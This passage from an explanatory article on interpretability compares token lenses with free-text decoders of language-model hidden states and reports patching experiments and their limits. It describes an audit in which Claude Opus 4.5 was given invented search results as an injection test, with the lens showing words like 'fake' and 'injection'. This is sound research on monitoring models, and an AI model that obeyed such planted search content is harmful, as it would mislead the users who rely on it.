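Changing the question avoids this difficulty. If the crosswords take 12 minutes each instead of 10, the decoded "30" should become "36". Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested each decoded step with three such changes. In the most readable model, based on GPT-2 Small, they could assemble a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of the three tests, and for 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. They don't claim that the model uses these steps to reach its answer, since showing that would require an intervention.

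Such an intervention has to measure the model's answer as well as the lens reading. Mazaheri copied parts of layer 39 from a run with a passage in one language into a run with a passage in another. Copying the whole hidden state, the attention output or a single head shifted the lens reading towards the first language by amounts within 12 per cent of each other, but their effects on the score of the corresponding answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Copying the whole state changed the model's choice to that answer in 29 of 80 cases, while copying the attention output did so in one.

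### Decoders that write sentences

Free-text decoders describe a hidden state in sentences, so they can express phrases and relations that a list of tokens can't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions two kinds besides Patchscopes. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about a hidden state. Natural-language autoencoders turn the state into text and then try to rebuild the state from the text.

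One of the paper's safety tests shows what such a decoder could add. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The Jacobian lens returned "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". These words suggest that the model distrusted something, but they don't identify what it distrusted, as a sentence such as "the search results are an attempted prompt injection" would.

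Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text decoders take much more compute to run and may describe content that isn't in the state. A language model can write a fluent description from very little information by filling the gaps with what is usually true. Training an autoencoder to rebuild the state should discourage this, but it wouldn't penalize a false detail that doesn't make the rebuilt state worse.

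These decoders can also miss information. Mazaheri cites a 2026 study by Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva of activation oracles that fail to report particular concepts, even though the information can still be decoded from inside the oracle. A lens takes less compute and applies the same fixed calculation to every state, so it is a useful check on a written description. If an oracle describes the model as treating the search results as fake, a researcher can look for "fake" in the lens output, replace the invented results with genuine ones, and see whether the word disappears.
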